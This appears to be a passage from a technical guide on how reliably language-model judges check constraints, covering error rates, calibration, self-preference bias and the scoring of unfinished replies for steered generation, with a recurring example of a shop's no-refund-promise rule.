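The violations in MCJudgeBench are mistakes that a model made while trying to follow instructions. Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, respond to 141 instructions, because a stronger model would have met nearly every constraint. Judges then labelled each constraint in a response "yes", "partial" or "no" according to whether it was met. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning had the highest macro-F1, at 0.637. All the judges that Lee and colleagues examined label by label did best on "yes", worse on "no" and worst on "partial". Most judges called a partly met constraint "yes" more often than "partial". For example, a judge might pass a reply that avoids the word "promise" but strongly hints at a refund. But the test contains only 65 "no" and 33 "partial" labels, so small differences between judges may be due to chance.

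*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) is larger, with 842 instructions and 6,011 responses from 16 models. People judged that the responses followed 74.6% of the constraints. Each instruction has several responses from the same model, so the test also measures whether a judge can rank them. One response counts as better than another only if it meets every constraint the other meets and at least one more. The judge's ranking is based on the share of constraints it marks as followed.

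Wen and colleagues compare rankings using Kendall correlation, which is 1 when every pair is in the right order and 0 when as many pairs are in the wrong order as in the right one. Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.609, against 0.755 for people who hadn't helped build the dataset. If there were no ties, Gemini 3 Pro would have ordered about 80% of pairs correctly, and the people about 88%. GPT-5.1 reached 0.525, DeepSeek-V3.2 0.395 and Llama 3.1 8B only 0.089.

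Judges mainly struggle to find violations. Gemini 3 Pro had an F1 score of 0.909 on followed constraints and 0.681 on violated ones, while DeepSeek-V3.2 had 0.882 and 0.496. Wen and colleagues average F1 over instructions, so the two error rates can only be estimated. Treating the averages as if they came from one pool gives Gemini 3 Pro an FAR of very roughly 40% and an FRR of about 5%. The same calculation gives the people an FAR of about 30%. Many of these violations are therefore hard for people to spot too.

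*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) reports quite different results. For its test of judges, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 each wrote two answers to 500 tasks, one meant to satisfy a given constraint and one meant to violate it. The four judges passed 0.7% to 1.7% of the violating answers and failed 8.9% to 15.1% of the satisfying ones.

These judges aren't necessarily better at finding violations than Gemini 3 Pro. A model that deliberately breaks a rule probably breaks it plainly. Canaverde and colleagues had also removed subjective constraints by keeping those on which three judges usually agreed, and they then tested those three judges and one other. The high FRR may also be partly an artefact. The researchers labelled each answer by what the writer had been told to do, and inspected only a subset of the answers. If a writer tried to satisfy a constraint and failed, a judge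 that correctly rejected the answer would count as wrong.

### Finding the relevant passage

A judge may also miss a violation because it looks in the wrong place. In *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026), models write documents in which most constraints apply to a single section, or to one table, list or code block. People labelled 305 pairs of a constraint and a response, of which 227 were satisfied and 78 violated. Goldstein and colleagues gave judges either the original request and the whole response, or a short request for one section and only the part that the constraint governs. Their published counts yield both error rates, shown here beside two of the judges from SEQUOR:

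| Test | Judge | Text shown | FAR | FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canaverde and colleagues | GPT-oss-120B | Whole answer | 0.7% | 11.5% |
| Canaverde and colleagues | GLM-4.7 | Whole answer | 1.3% | 8.9% |
| Goldstein and colleagues | Gemma 4 31B | Whole document | 87.2% | 1.3% |
| Goldstein and colleagues | Gemma 4 31B | Governed part | 57.7% | 2.6% |
| Goldstein and colleagues | Qwen2.5 32B | Whole document | 94.9% | 9.7% |
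| Goldstein and colleagues | Qwen2.5 32B | Governed part | 37.2% | 42.3% |

When shown the whole document, both judges accepted almost everything. Showing them less of the text helped a lot, although Gemma 4 still accepted more than half of the violations. Qwen2.5 caught more of them but also rejected 42% of the good text. Its overall accuracy was 59%, below the 74% that a judge would get by always accepting. A shop that fears unauthorised promises might still prefer Qwen2.5 because it catches more violations.

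Some of the difference between the two judges may come from the passing mark. Each judge rated texts from 1 to 5, and Goldstein and colleagues set the passing mark by hand at 4. They also chose the sample partly based on Qwen2.5's earlier judgments, so the exact rates, especially for that judge, may not hold in ordinary use.

If 50 of every 1,000 drafts promise a refund and the shop sends only those that the judge passes, about one reply in 2,400 would contain a promise at GPT-oss-120B's rates in SEQUOR. At Gemma 4's rates on the governed part of a document, 29 of the 50 bad drafts would get through, and 3% of the replies sent would contain a promise, compared with 5% without a judge. The shop's replies are short, like the answers in SEQUOR, but its violations would mostly be accidental, like those in the other tests, so it can't rely on either set of rates and has to measure its own. Labelling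 1,000 drafts would yield only about 50 violations, and a measured FAR of 20% would therefore have a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points.

### Stronger judges

Better models come closer to human accuracy when the criteria are clear. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 human-labelled pairs of a criterion and an output. On research reports averaging 7,100 tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, compared with 94.5% for people. On records of coding sessions averaging 49,400 tokens, GPT-5.4 reached 89.4% and people 90.5%. Smaller models lost much more accuracy on the longer texts. Qwen3.5 9B, for example, fell from 88.1% to 71.6%.

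By the same measure, Gemma 4 scored only about 56% in LIFT when it saw whole documents, and 70% when it saw the part each constraint governed. Peng and colleagues used stronger judges, which explains some of the difference, but they had also removed criteria that were subjective, combined several conditions, or couldn't be settled from the available evidence. People who write their own constraints can do some of this filtering themselves, for example by testing one aspect at a time, as advised earlier.

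Judges with similar scores can make different mistakes. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, two judges' sets of errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding sessions. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding sessions, where it often treated optional conditions as compulsory, but permissive on reports, where it accepted near-matches. A judge's strictness on one task is therefore a poor guide to how strictly it will apply another requirement, such as a refund rule.

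In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), three judges, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the same verdict on 81.5% of 454 medical criteria. If every criterion has a correct yes-or-no answer, at least one judge was wrong on the remaining 18.5%. Greater agreement between judges doesn't necessarily mean they are more accurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to clarify scoring instructions without using human labels, and five judges then agreed more with one another but no more with people.

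### Which constraints are hard to check

Judges tend to be most accurate when the standard is explicit. Wen and colleagues found that judges agreed most with human labels on numerical and format constraints. The gap between judges and people was largest on style and on "situation", a category that requires understanding social context. Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern in research reports. Criteria about logic and facts were generally harder to judge than those about format, and GPT-5.4 scored 95.1% on format and 86.4% on logic. In MCJudgeBench, several judges changed their verdicts unusually often on faithfulness to the supplied material when the prompt or the response changed only in form, and some also did so on factual accuracy.

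Judges make errors even when a requirement is explicit. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used instructions that a program can check exactly, such as a ban on commas. Twelve judges agreed with the program on 81% to 91% of the verdicts. A plain word limit should be checked by a program. But Wen and colleagues note that code struggles with "Generate 10 titles, each no more than 8 words", because it must first work out which parts of the response are titles. A judge could extract the titles, and code could then count the words.

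The refund rule is a content constraint, and how hard it is to check depends on the reply. "We'll refund you on Friday" is easy to check. "You won't be out of pocket" is harder because the judge has to consider how a customer would understand it, which is closer to the situation constraints that judges handle badly.

Peng and colleagues describe two common mistakes that would affect such replies. Judges sometimes accept partial evidence as full compliance, and sometimes add requirements that aren't in the criterion. In one condensed example, an assistant rightly refused to reveal a secret key but disclosed the hidden rule that forbade it. The criterion was about disclosing hidden instructions, yet the judge passed the response because the assistant had refused to reveal the key. A judge could make the same mistake with "I can't promise a refund, but the money will be back on your card by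 Friday."

Judges also make mistakes when the operator and the user want different things. Wen and colleagues found that judges comparing two responses often preferred the one that obeyed the user over the one that obeyed the system prompt, where an operator puts its rules. On a subset with many such conflicts, most judges ranked responses worse than chance, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had a correlation of −0.474. The shop's rule conflicts directly with what its customer wants, so asking "Which reply is better?" risks this error. The shop should instead ask whether each reply breaks the rule.

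### When there are many constraints

Wen and colleagues found that judges ranked responses less accurately as the number of constraints grew. The judges were also less accurate in conversations of four or more turns and on responses from stronger models, which are probably more alike and contain subtler faults. Lee and colleagues found that most judges changed their verdicts most often on instructions with two constraints, and less often on longer lists. The two results are compatible because a judge can consistently give the same wrong verdict.

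A longer list of constraints also produces more false rejections, even if the judge's accuracy on each constraint stays the same. If errors are independent, at GPT-oss-120B's FRR of 11.5% in SEQUOR, a reply that satisfies three constraints passes all three checks only 69% of the time. A reply that breaks one of them passes only if the judge misses that violation and also passes the other two. Adding constraints therefore requires more drafts but, by this calculation, doesn't let more violations through.

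### Reasoning and repeated verdicts

In the study by Wang and colleagues, older judges were often less accurate when they gave a brief explanation before the verdict. Models that reason at length, however, generally judge better when they do so. In MCJudgeBench, reasoning raised macro-F1 by 0.018 to 0.051 for all four models tested with and without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the largest gain, but its plain accuracy fell from 85.5% to 83.6%. In SEQUOR, the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B wrongly rejected 11.9% of answers that met the requirements, compared with 15.1% for the ordinary version. In IF-RewardBench, turning reasoning off lowered GLM-4.6's correlation from 0.422 to 0.284.

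Reasoning can also make verdicts less repeatable. Lee and colleagues ran each judge five times on the same input at a temperature of 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave differing labels on 2.9% of constraints without reasoning and 14.1% with it, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 became slightly more consistent with reasoning. The small open models were the least consistent, with Llama 3.2 3B giving differing labels on 35.4% of constraints.

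A program can reduce this variation by asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict. Five votes raised GLM-4.6's correlation in IF-RewardBench from 0.422 to 0.484 but barely helped Qwen3 32B, and more than seven brought no further gain for either. Peng and colleagues also found that three to five votes gave most of the benefit. Voting can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time, and some judges vary too little for it to matter. In *Rubricon* (2026), for example, GPT-5 mini's verdicts in eight runs agreed on 97.2% of criteria. If the budget allows, a verdict from a different model may be more useful than a fourth vote from the same one, because the strongest judges' errors overlap little.

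### Does a score of 0.8 mean 80%?

Error rates describe verdicts, but many steering methods use the score itself, so the judge's calibration matters too. To measure it, researchers sort labelled texts into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin, $\bar s_b$, with the share of texts that comply, $c_b$. The *expected calibration error* averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of texts $n_b$ out of a total of $n$:

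$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \bar s_b - c_b \rvert$$

Suppose the shop labels 300 replies that scored about 0.95, of which 285 comply, and 100 that scored about 0.80, of which 65 comply. The gaps are 0 and 0.15, so the ECE is less than 0.04 despite the serious gap in the lower bin. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which tested 14 models, therefore also used other measures, including the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin, and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0.

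A well-calibrated judge isn't necessarily useful. If 95% of replies comply and the judge gives every reply a score of 0.95, its scores are perfectly calibrated but don't distinguish the replies that comply from those that don't.

Judges' usual fault is overconfidence. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) treats this as an established finding and tries to correct it with simple classifiers that use the judge's internal activations. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* compared pairs of responses and found that those with a stated chance of winning above 0.8 had an average stated chance of 0.88 but won 76% of the time. Those with a stated chance between 0.6 and 0.8 averaged 0.69 but won only 46% of the time. Most of the token probabilities were below 0.2 or above 0.8.

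Temperature scaling, the correction described earlier, can repair some of this. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained a small classifier to compare answers with reference answers, and found that a temperature of 1.75, or α = 0.57, made the classifier's probabilities almost perfectly calibrated. The same temperature would turn 0.88 into 0.76, which is exactly the correction required in the top bin of stated probabilities. But temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5, so it can't turn 0.69 into 0.46. Doing that would require also shifting the scores up or down, or adjusting each bin separately. With 490 pairs spread over five bins, though, part of this irregularity may be chance.

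A correction may also stop working when the task changes. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) examines this problem and reports that the earlier calibration studies it reviews didn't test whether a correction fitted on one task carries over to another. If the shop edits its rule, it shouldn't assume the old correction still applies.

Calibration determines whether the shop can derive a passing mark from costs alone. If a false acceptance costs $a$ and a false rejection costs $r$, passing a reply with a true compliance probability of $s$ is the cheaper choice when

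$$s > \frac{a}{a + r}$$

If an unauthorised promise is 49 times as bad as having to write another draft, the threshold is 0.98. An overconfident judge will give scores above 0.98 to many replies whose real chance of compliance is lower. It is safer to choose the threshold directly from labelled replies, by raising it until the FAR is acceptable and then checking how many good replies the judge would reject. Goldstein and colleagues similarly suggest fitting their hand-set threshold to labels.

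### When the judge wrote the text

One model often serves as both generator and judge, which creates a risk of *self-preference*, the tendency to favour one's own text. A judge may rate its own text highly because the text is good, or because it rates everything highly, so a fair measure has to rule out both explanations. Pombal and colleagues count only criteria that a text fails, and compare

$$\frac{\text{FAR on the judge's own texts}}{\text{average FAR on texts from unrelated models}}$$

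A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On instructions that a program can check, eleven of twelve judges had ratios above 1, but only two of those results were statistically significant, including Qwen3 235B's ratio of 1.30. On programming problems, where the criteria were whether code passes particular tests, the ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5.

GPT-5's ratio is hard to interpret because GPT-5 judged 97% of these criteria correctly, so the ratio compares rare events, and because a strong programmer's remaining mistakes may be harder for any judge to see. Pombal and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty by grouping texts according to how often all twelve judges had assessed them correctly. GPT-5's ratio fell but stayed above 7 in three of the four groups, so difficulty explains only part of it.

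The bias varies widely between models and kinds of criteria. In a test on medical conversations that used the majority vote of five judges as the reference, GPT-5's scores favored its own output by more than 4 points out of 100, while Llama 4 Maverick scored its own output more strictly than that of other models. Criteria that describe a fault were more prone to the bias than those that describe a merit. The shop's checklist item "promises a refund", which has a negative weight, describes a fault.

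Hiding the author's name does little to reduce a judge's preference for its own text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers more favourably than outside judges did, and revealing who wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort didn't reduce self-preference either. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Since the bias can extend to related models, a team that can afford only one judge would do better to choose one from a different family than the generator.

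In steering, all the drafts usually come from one generator, so a judge that is generally lenient towards that generator's text raises every score. This makes a fixed passing mark too easy to reach but may not change how the drafts rank. The ranking would be less accurate if the judge favoured the draft most like its own writing. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges preferred text to which they assigned high probability, whereas Pombal and colleagues found that judges' preferences were more closely linked to length and to the judge's ability to recognise its own writing.

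### Sensitivity to style

Length is the best-studied stylistic influence on judges, and the results conflict. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a bias of less than 0.011 towards longer responses in all 21 judges it audited, and concluded that the problem had shrunk considerably since 2023. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found biases of 0.24 to 0.44 towards expanded responses in three models, almost none in GPT-4o, and a preference of 0.12 for the shorter response in a Claude model. The two papers used different judges and measures of bias, and *Reliability without Validity* warns against applying its result to other tasks. Both also asked judges to compare responses, which leaves more room for taste than asking whether a response follows one rule.

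Lee and colleagues tested whether style affects judges' verdicts on individual constraints. They had a model reword or rearrange responses, and kept 201 versions for which people confirmed that every label still held. Depending on the judge, 3.6% to 7.5% of verdicts still changed. The changes corrected errors about as often as they introduced them, so this sensitivity looks more like noise than a consistent preference. Such noise matters little for a single reply, but a program that generates many drafts and keeps the highest-scoring one may select one that violates a constraint because its wording happened to make the judge miss the violation.

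## Judging text that is not finished

A program that steers a reply while the generator is still writing has to score unfinished replies, but people write constraints for whole ones. The question "Does this reply promise a refund?" is clear for a complete reply. For the unfinished reply "I understand, and we will", the judge could assess whether those words already contain a promise, whether the reply can still end without one, or whether it probably will. If the prompt doesn't specify which, the judge may assess any of the three.

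### So far, still possible, or probable

| Constraint | Prefix | Met so far? | Can it still be met? | Will it probably be met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never promise a refund | "I understand, and we will" | Yes | Yes | Fairly likely |
| Never promise a refund | "You'll have your money back by Friday." | No | No | No |
| End with an apology | "Thank you for the photos." | No | Yes | Depends on the generator's habits |
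| End with an apology | "I'm sorry about the kettle." | Yes | Yes | Depends on what follows |

If "never promise a refund" forbids a promise anywhere in the reply, a prefix can permanently break the rule, because no later sentence removes the promise. If the shop only cares about what the customer finally understands, a later correction such as "Sorry, that was wrong, the returns team decides" might repair the damage, so the wording of the constraint has to make clear which is meant. A prefix can't permanently satisfy the rule, because the next sentence may contain a promise. A prefix can permanently satisfy "Mention the returns page" but can't permanently break it, because a later sentence can still mention the page. "End with an apology" can't be judged until the reply ends.

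If the program asked the judge whether the text so far meets "end with an apology", it would penalise every sentence that isn't an apology, and the generator would apologise from beginning to end. The same question does less harm with the refund rule, but the judge detects the problem late. "I'm delighted to tell you that your money" passes because it contains no promise. The program must then block "is on its way" and "will be back by Friday", which leaves continuations with a low probability under the generator, such as "matters to us", so the reply complies but reads oddly.

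### The prefix value

The prefix value, which Bayes' rule requires, answers the question of whether the constraint will probably be met. Writing $c$ for a possible continuation of the prefix, it is

$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \sum_{c} p(c \mid x, y_{\le t})\;\mathbb{1}[\,y_{\le t}\,c \text{ meets the constraint}\,]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the completed text complies and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the shop lets the generator finish "I understand, and we will" 100 times, and 30 of the replies promise a refund. The estimated prefix value is 0.70. A judge asked only about the words so far may answer 0.99, and it would be right about those words.

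The difference matters when the program compares openings. Suppose "I understand, and our returns team" leads to a promise in 5 of 100 continuations, so its value is 0.95. Bayes' rule then raises the odds of this opening relative to the other by a factor of 0.95 / 0.70, or 1.36. If the judge instead scores both openings 0.99, the odds don't change.

Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, define the value of a prefix in the same way, but with any measure of quality in place of a yes-or-no constraint. They note that this value is the best possible way to score a prefix when the program commits to one prefix and returns one completion of it. If the program collects several drafts and chooses later, the benefit of extending a prefix also depends on the drafts it already has. For example, a shop that already has a compliant but curt reply can take the risk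 of extending a less certain prefix that might produce a warmer one.

The value depends on both the prefix and the generator. If the shop adds "never promise refunds" to the generator's prompt, perhaps 3 of 100 continuations will contain a promise instead of 30, and the same five words will have a value of 0.97. In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) consider this dependence a defect, because steering is supposed to improve the generator. In their example, one prefix leads with equal probability to the best response, worth 6, or to a response worth −6, so its expected value is 0. A second prefix always leads to a response worth 4. A program that follows expected values picks the second prefix and never reaches the best response. They propose scoring each prefix by its best possible completion, which would give the first prefix 6 and the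 second 4.

Scoring an opening by its best completion is right if the program can search the continuations and recognise the best one. If it writes a single continuation and sends it, half the customers get the response worth −6. With a yes-or-no rule, this method also fails to distinguish between openings that haven't yet broken the rule. "I'm delighted to tell you that your money" can still end harmlessly, so it would score 1, like all the others. To reproduce the generator's distribution conditioned on compliance, the program needs the expected score of the unsteered generator's completions.

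### What judges make of fragments

Some judges' scores hardly change when the end of a text is missing. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a test of judges on answers from an AI dental hygiene coach, compared 35 answers that broke off early with 365 that didn't. Granite-4.2-30B gave the two groups almost the same average score for correctness, 0.936 and 0.935, but scored the truncated answers lower for following instructions. GPT-6.1 Sol rated the truncated answers slightly higher for completeness, at 0.807 against 0.781. The two groups contained different answers, so differences in content may have hidden some of the effect of truncation.

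Tu and colleagues tested whether a model's scores can identify which of two prefixes is on course to meet a constraint. For required keywords, they built 993 pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair contained all the keywords, and ChatGPT wrote the other from the same opening words but left some keywords out. A model ranked a pair correctly if it gave the sentence with all the keywords the higher score, and accuracy on these whole sentences was high. Tu and colleagues then cut both sentences down to prefixes that differed only in the last word. One prefix ended with the next word from the sentence that had all the keywords, and the other ended with a word drawn at random from the sentence that lacked some. Accuracy dropped sharply, to just above 60% for many open models of 2023, while guessing would give 50%.

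Part of this drop was unavoidable. A last word like "the" is little evidence of whether "snow" will appear later, and a prefix with the wrong last word can still lead to a sentence with every keyword. Each label also comes from a single continuation, while the prefix value is an average over all of them, so even a perfect estimate of that value would rank some pairs "incorrectly". Steering decoding with these weak scores still increased the share of required words in the output.

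The other two tests are less informative about prefixes. For toxicity, Tu and colleagues paired human-rated continuations of the same prompt, making 2,720 pairs. Most open models scored above 50% on the whole continuations, and several scored above 60%. But near-ties didn't count as errors, and the test had the sign problem described earlier. The prefix version kept only the prompt and the first word of each continuation, so models had very little text to judge. Each of the 2,000 factual pairs contained one claim that a piece of evidence supported and one that it didn't. Several models again scored above 60%, but all the claims were complete.

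The scores in these tests were mostly the likelihood of a description, and a current judge answering a direct question may do better. But a judge asked which of two fragments is better can still favor the one that leads to a worse response, since a polite opening can precede a bad answer. In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) took pairs of responses of which people had preferred one, cut both to the same length, and had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 compare the fragments in place of people. The preference between fragments matched the preference between the full responses less than 45% of the time at 5 tokens and less than 65% at 50 tokens.

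### Reward models trained on finished text

Much of the evidence about scoring prefixes comes from reward models rather than prompted judges. A *reward model* is a network trained to output a number for a response, usually from pairs of complete responses in which people preferred one. It doesn't read a constraint and can't be asked how an unfinished response will turn out, so findings about reward models apply only partly to judges.

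Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, argue that such a model may give prefixes meaningless scores. The usual training method assumes that people prefer response $y^w$ to response $y^l$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(r(x, y^w) - r(x, y^l)\big)$$

and adjusts the reward $r$ to make the observed preferences as probable as possible. Only complete responses enter this formula, so training places no condition on the score of a prefix. Rashid and colleagues prove that a model can minimise the training loss while assigning any number at all to any prefix. In their extreme example, the reward is zero at every token except the last, which receives the whole reward for the response. If a program adds this reward to the generator's log-probabilities, it changes nothing until the final token, when the text is already written.

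The theorem establishes what training permits, but a real network may not behave that way. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) tested one reward model built on DeBERTa, a small text-reading network. Using 50 prompts, it compared the model's scores for partial responses by Llama 3.1 8B with its scores for the finished responses. The correlation was 0.51 after one block and 0.97 after three. Kendall correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.84. If there were no ties, this means that about 71% of pairs were in the same order as in the final scores after one block, and 92% after three.

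These results don't contradict the theorem. A network tends to give similar texts similar scores, even though its training doesn't require this for prefixes. The blocks were also large, at 32 tokens each in a response of at most 128, so three blocks covered at least three quarters of the text. The correlation of 0.51 is more relevant to early steering, and it accounts for only about a quarter of the variance in the final scores. If the calculation pooled all the prompts, some of that correlation may come from prompts that produce low scores whatever the response, which doesn't help in choosing between two continuations of the same prompt.

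Quamar and colleagues compared the model with its own later judgment, which is easier to match than human preferences. Xie and colleagues compared against human preferences and found that reward models trained on full responses picked the right prefix only 57% of the time at 5 tokens and 60% at 50. Such a reward model may be adequate for a program that chooses among whole blocks late in a response, but the evidence is much less encouraging for one that compares candidates differing in a single early token.

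### Finishing the text and judging the result

The most direct remedy is to let the generator complete the prefix several times and have the judge score the completed texts. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) does this to produce training data for a model that warns of unsafe text during generation. With $M$ continuations and a judge score $s$ for each finished text, the estimate is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} s\big(x,\, y_{\le t}\, c^{(m)}\big)$$

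In that paper the score measures danger, so the average score is a risk, and one minus the risk corresponds to the prefix value. A prefix that usually leads to harmless text gets a low risk even if the text it came from ended badly. The judge only has to read finished text, which is easier than judging a prefix.

The estimate is noisy when $M$ is small. For a true value of 0.70, the standard error is about 0.05 with 100 continuations and 0.11 with 16. If two prefixes have true values of 0.70 and 0.80, estimates from 16 continuations each will fail to rank the better one higher about a third of the time.

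Sampling more continuations doesn't remove the judge's errors, which distort this estimate as they distort an estimated compliance rate. With a false rejection rate of 10% and a false acceptance rate of 20%, the opening with a value of 0.70 would be estimated at 0.69, and the one with a value of 0.95 at 0.865. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 0.25 to 0.175. If the judge is more lenient towards one kind of continuation than another, the order can change too.

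The larger obstacle is the amount of computation. Steering one reply token by token was estimated earlier to take 20,000 judgements. With 16 continuations per prefix, that becomes 320,000 continuations to generate and judge. A sentence-by-sentence search with 20 judgements would need 320, which a shop might accept for a few difficult cases. The shop could also have a smaller model write the continuations, but the result would then be the smaller model's prefix value.

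### Asking about the future

Asking the judge to predict how a reply will finish takes far less computation than generating continuations, because it needs only one call per prefix. The shop could replace "Does this reply promise a refund?" with "An assistant is partway through the reply below. Out of 100 ways it might finish, how many would promise the customer her money back?" The prompt must also include the customer's message and the generator's instructions, because both affect what will follow.

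*FreoStream* (2026), a method for checking text while a model is still writing it, uses a related prompt. It gives a model the prefix and asks it to summarize the most likely content to come, emphasizing probable developments over rare ones. This produces an explicit prediction that a person can read. For a rule like the shop's, though, the prompt has to ask for a probability, or at least for several different endings, because a summary of the most likely future can leave out a less likely violation. After "I understand, and we will", 70 of 100 replies contain no promise, so an accurate summary would say that the shop will look into the complaint. A judge that read only this summary could return to a score of 0.99 and miss the 30% risk of a promise.

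A judge that predicts how another model will finish a text may base its prediction on the ending it would have written itself. The shop can test for this by sampling the other model's continuations of a few dozen prefixes and comparing them with the judge's predictions. This takes far less computation than sampling during every reply, and shows whether the judge at least ranks the prefixes correctly.

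### Training on prefixes

A program can also collect the continuations once, in advance, and train a model to predict the outcome from the prefix. FUDGE, by Yang and Klein, did this with labels for a single attribute. Rashid and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to preferences. If people preferred one full response to another, each prefix of the preferred response is labeled better than the same-length prefix of the other. Many of the individual labels are wrong, but with enough data, the difference between the model's scores for two prefixes comes to reflect the probability that the first belongs to the preferred response and the second to the other.

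The gains from training on prefixes were uneven. When both methods chose tokens greedily, training on prefixes raised the average reward of summaries, as scored by a separate reward model, from 1.57 to 2.06, with standard errors of about 0.2. On dialogue, both methods scored −0.97. In a translation test, steering with a model trained only on full texts lowered the quality score from 31.7 to 29.4, and training on prefixes raised it to 33.2. The standard errors were about 3.5, so these differences could be due to chance.

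Rashid and colleagues (2025) point out a weakness in this method. The learned score depends on how often each prefix leads to winning or losing responses in the training data. If "I understand, and we will" appears there mostly in replies that promise refunds, the model learns to give it a low score, even if the shop's generator rarely continues that way. For steering, the remedy is to train on texts from the generator that will write the replies, and to retrain when the generator's prompt changes much.

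Xie and colleagues cut pairs of responses at random lengths and added a filter, which discarded pairs in which a reward model trained on full responses gave the losing response's fragment the higher score. They gave more weight to pairs with a larger gap between the two scores. Search methods guided by the resulting model scored 3.6% to 10.3% higher in evaluations by GPT-4. The filter is meant to preserve the model's ability to judge writing, but it removes the cases in which an opening looks better than what follows, and a model learning the refund rule would learn most from those cases.

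For a requirement stated in plain language, the judge could label the training data. The shop would sample replies, have the judge check the finished versions, cut them at random points and train a small model to predict the judge's verdict from the partial text. If the rule changed, the shop would have to rerun the judge and retrain the small model, but nobody would have to relabel replies by hand. The small model would learn the judge's mistakes on finished text and also make its own.

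Trained models can also report how far to trust their estimates. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, used mathematics problems with images, for which a dataset recorded how many of 16 continuations from each step reached the right answer. Standard training treats 11 successes out of 16 as a value of exactly 0.69, although another 16 continuations might well have produced 9 or 13. Their model instead predicts a distribution over possible values, with a mean $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$, and training favours distributions under which the observed count is probable. The standard deviation is

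$$\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa + 1}}$$

With $\mu = 0.70$, the standard deviation is 0.10 if $\kappa$ is 20 and 0.05 if $\kappa$ is 83. When the choice among 16 solutions took the model's uncertainty into account, average accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher than with standard training, depending on the underlying model. A second procedure stopped early when one solution was reliably ahead and otherwise drew new continuations from doubtful steps, using up to a third fewer tokens. A steering program could similarly sample extra continuations only for prefixes whose scores are uncertain.

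### How much a prefix helps

A high prefix value doesn't show that the prefix did any good. If 98 of 100 replies to an easy message comply anyway, an opening after which 95 comply has made matters slightly worse. Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, therefore measure *prefix gain*, the success rate with the prefix minus the success rate without it:

$$g(x, y_{\le t}) = V(x, y_{\le t}) - V(x, \varnothing)$$

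where $\varnothing$ is the empty prefix. The opening in the easy case has a gain of −0.03. If only 40 of 100 replies to an angrier message comply, an opening with a value of 0.70 has a gain of 0.30.

Zhou and colleagues estimated gains on mathematics problems by having a group of small models solve each problem with and without the prefix. They rescaled each model's gains, averaged them, and trained a scorer on 280,000 comparisons between prefixes for the same problem. On a set of competition problems, beam search with 100 initial candidates and Qwen2.5-3B as the generator reached 78.0% accuracy with this scorer, and 66.0% with a scorer trained on the same pool of prefixes to predict values. Results with a scorer trained to recognise correct steps got worse with more search. With Llama 3.1 8B as the generator, accuracy fell from 43.2% with 4 candidates to 23.0% with 100.

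Subtracting the baseline may not explain much of this improvement. All candidates for one prompt share the same $V(x, \varnothing)$, so for a single generator, gain and value rank them the same way. The training comparisons were also within one problem, where the baseline largely cancels. The advantage may instead come from averaging over several models, or from leaving out pairs on which those models disagreed. For the shop, gain is more useful for analysis because it separates openings that cause trouble from messages that would have caused trouble anyway.

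In the same experiment, the small models' gains followed very similar curves when averaged over positions in the solution. The models agreed only moderately on individual prefixes, though those with similar success rates agreed more. A small model that writes the continuations in place of the generator can therefore show roughly where replies go wrong, but it is less reliable for choosing between two particular prefixes, especially if it is much weaker than the generator.

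### Discarding a prefix

A program that merely lowers a prefix's score can change its mind later. If it discards the prefix, every reply that would have grown from it is gone, and Hariri and colleagues note that no amount of later computation can recover them. They call a check *sound for rejection* if, whenever a prefix fails it, every possible completion fails the constraint as well:

$$H(x, y_{\le t}) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{no completion of } y_{\le t} \text{ meets the constraint}$$

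Discarding an unfinished text is safe only if a check guarantees that no continuation can meet the requirement. Trained scorers and prompted judges generally don't provide this guarantee. Even a prefix with a value of 0.02 can't be rejected with certainty, because one continuation in fifty still complies.

Programs can supply sound checks for some formal constraints. For example, a program can reject a reply that has passed a limit of 120 words, because the reply can't become shorter. "End with an apology" never justifies rejecting a prefix on its own, but it can when combined with the word limit, since a reply that has used all 120 words without ending in an apology has no room to add one. Passing a sound check proves little, because even a check that never rejects anything is sound. The program therefore still needs prefix values to choose among the prefixes that pass.

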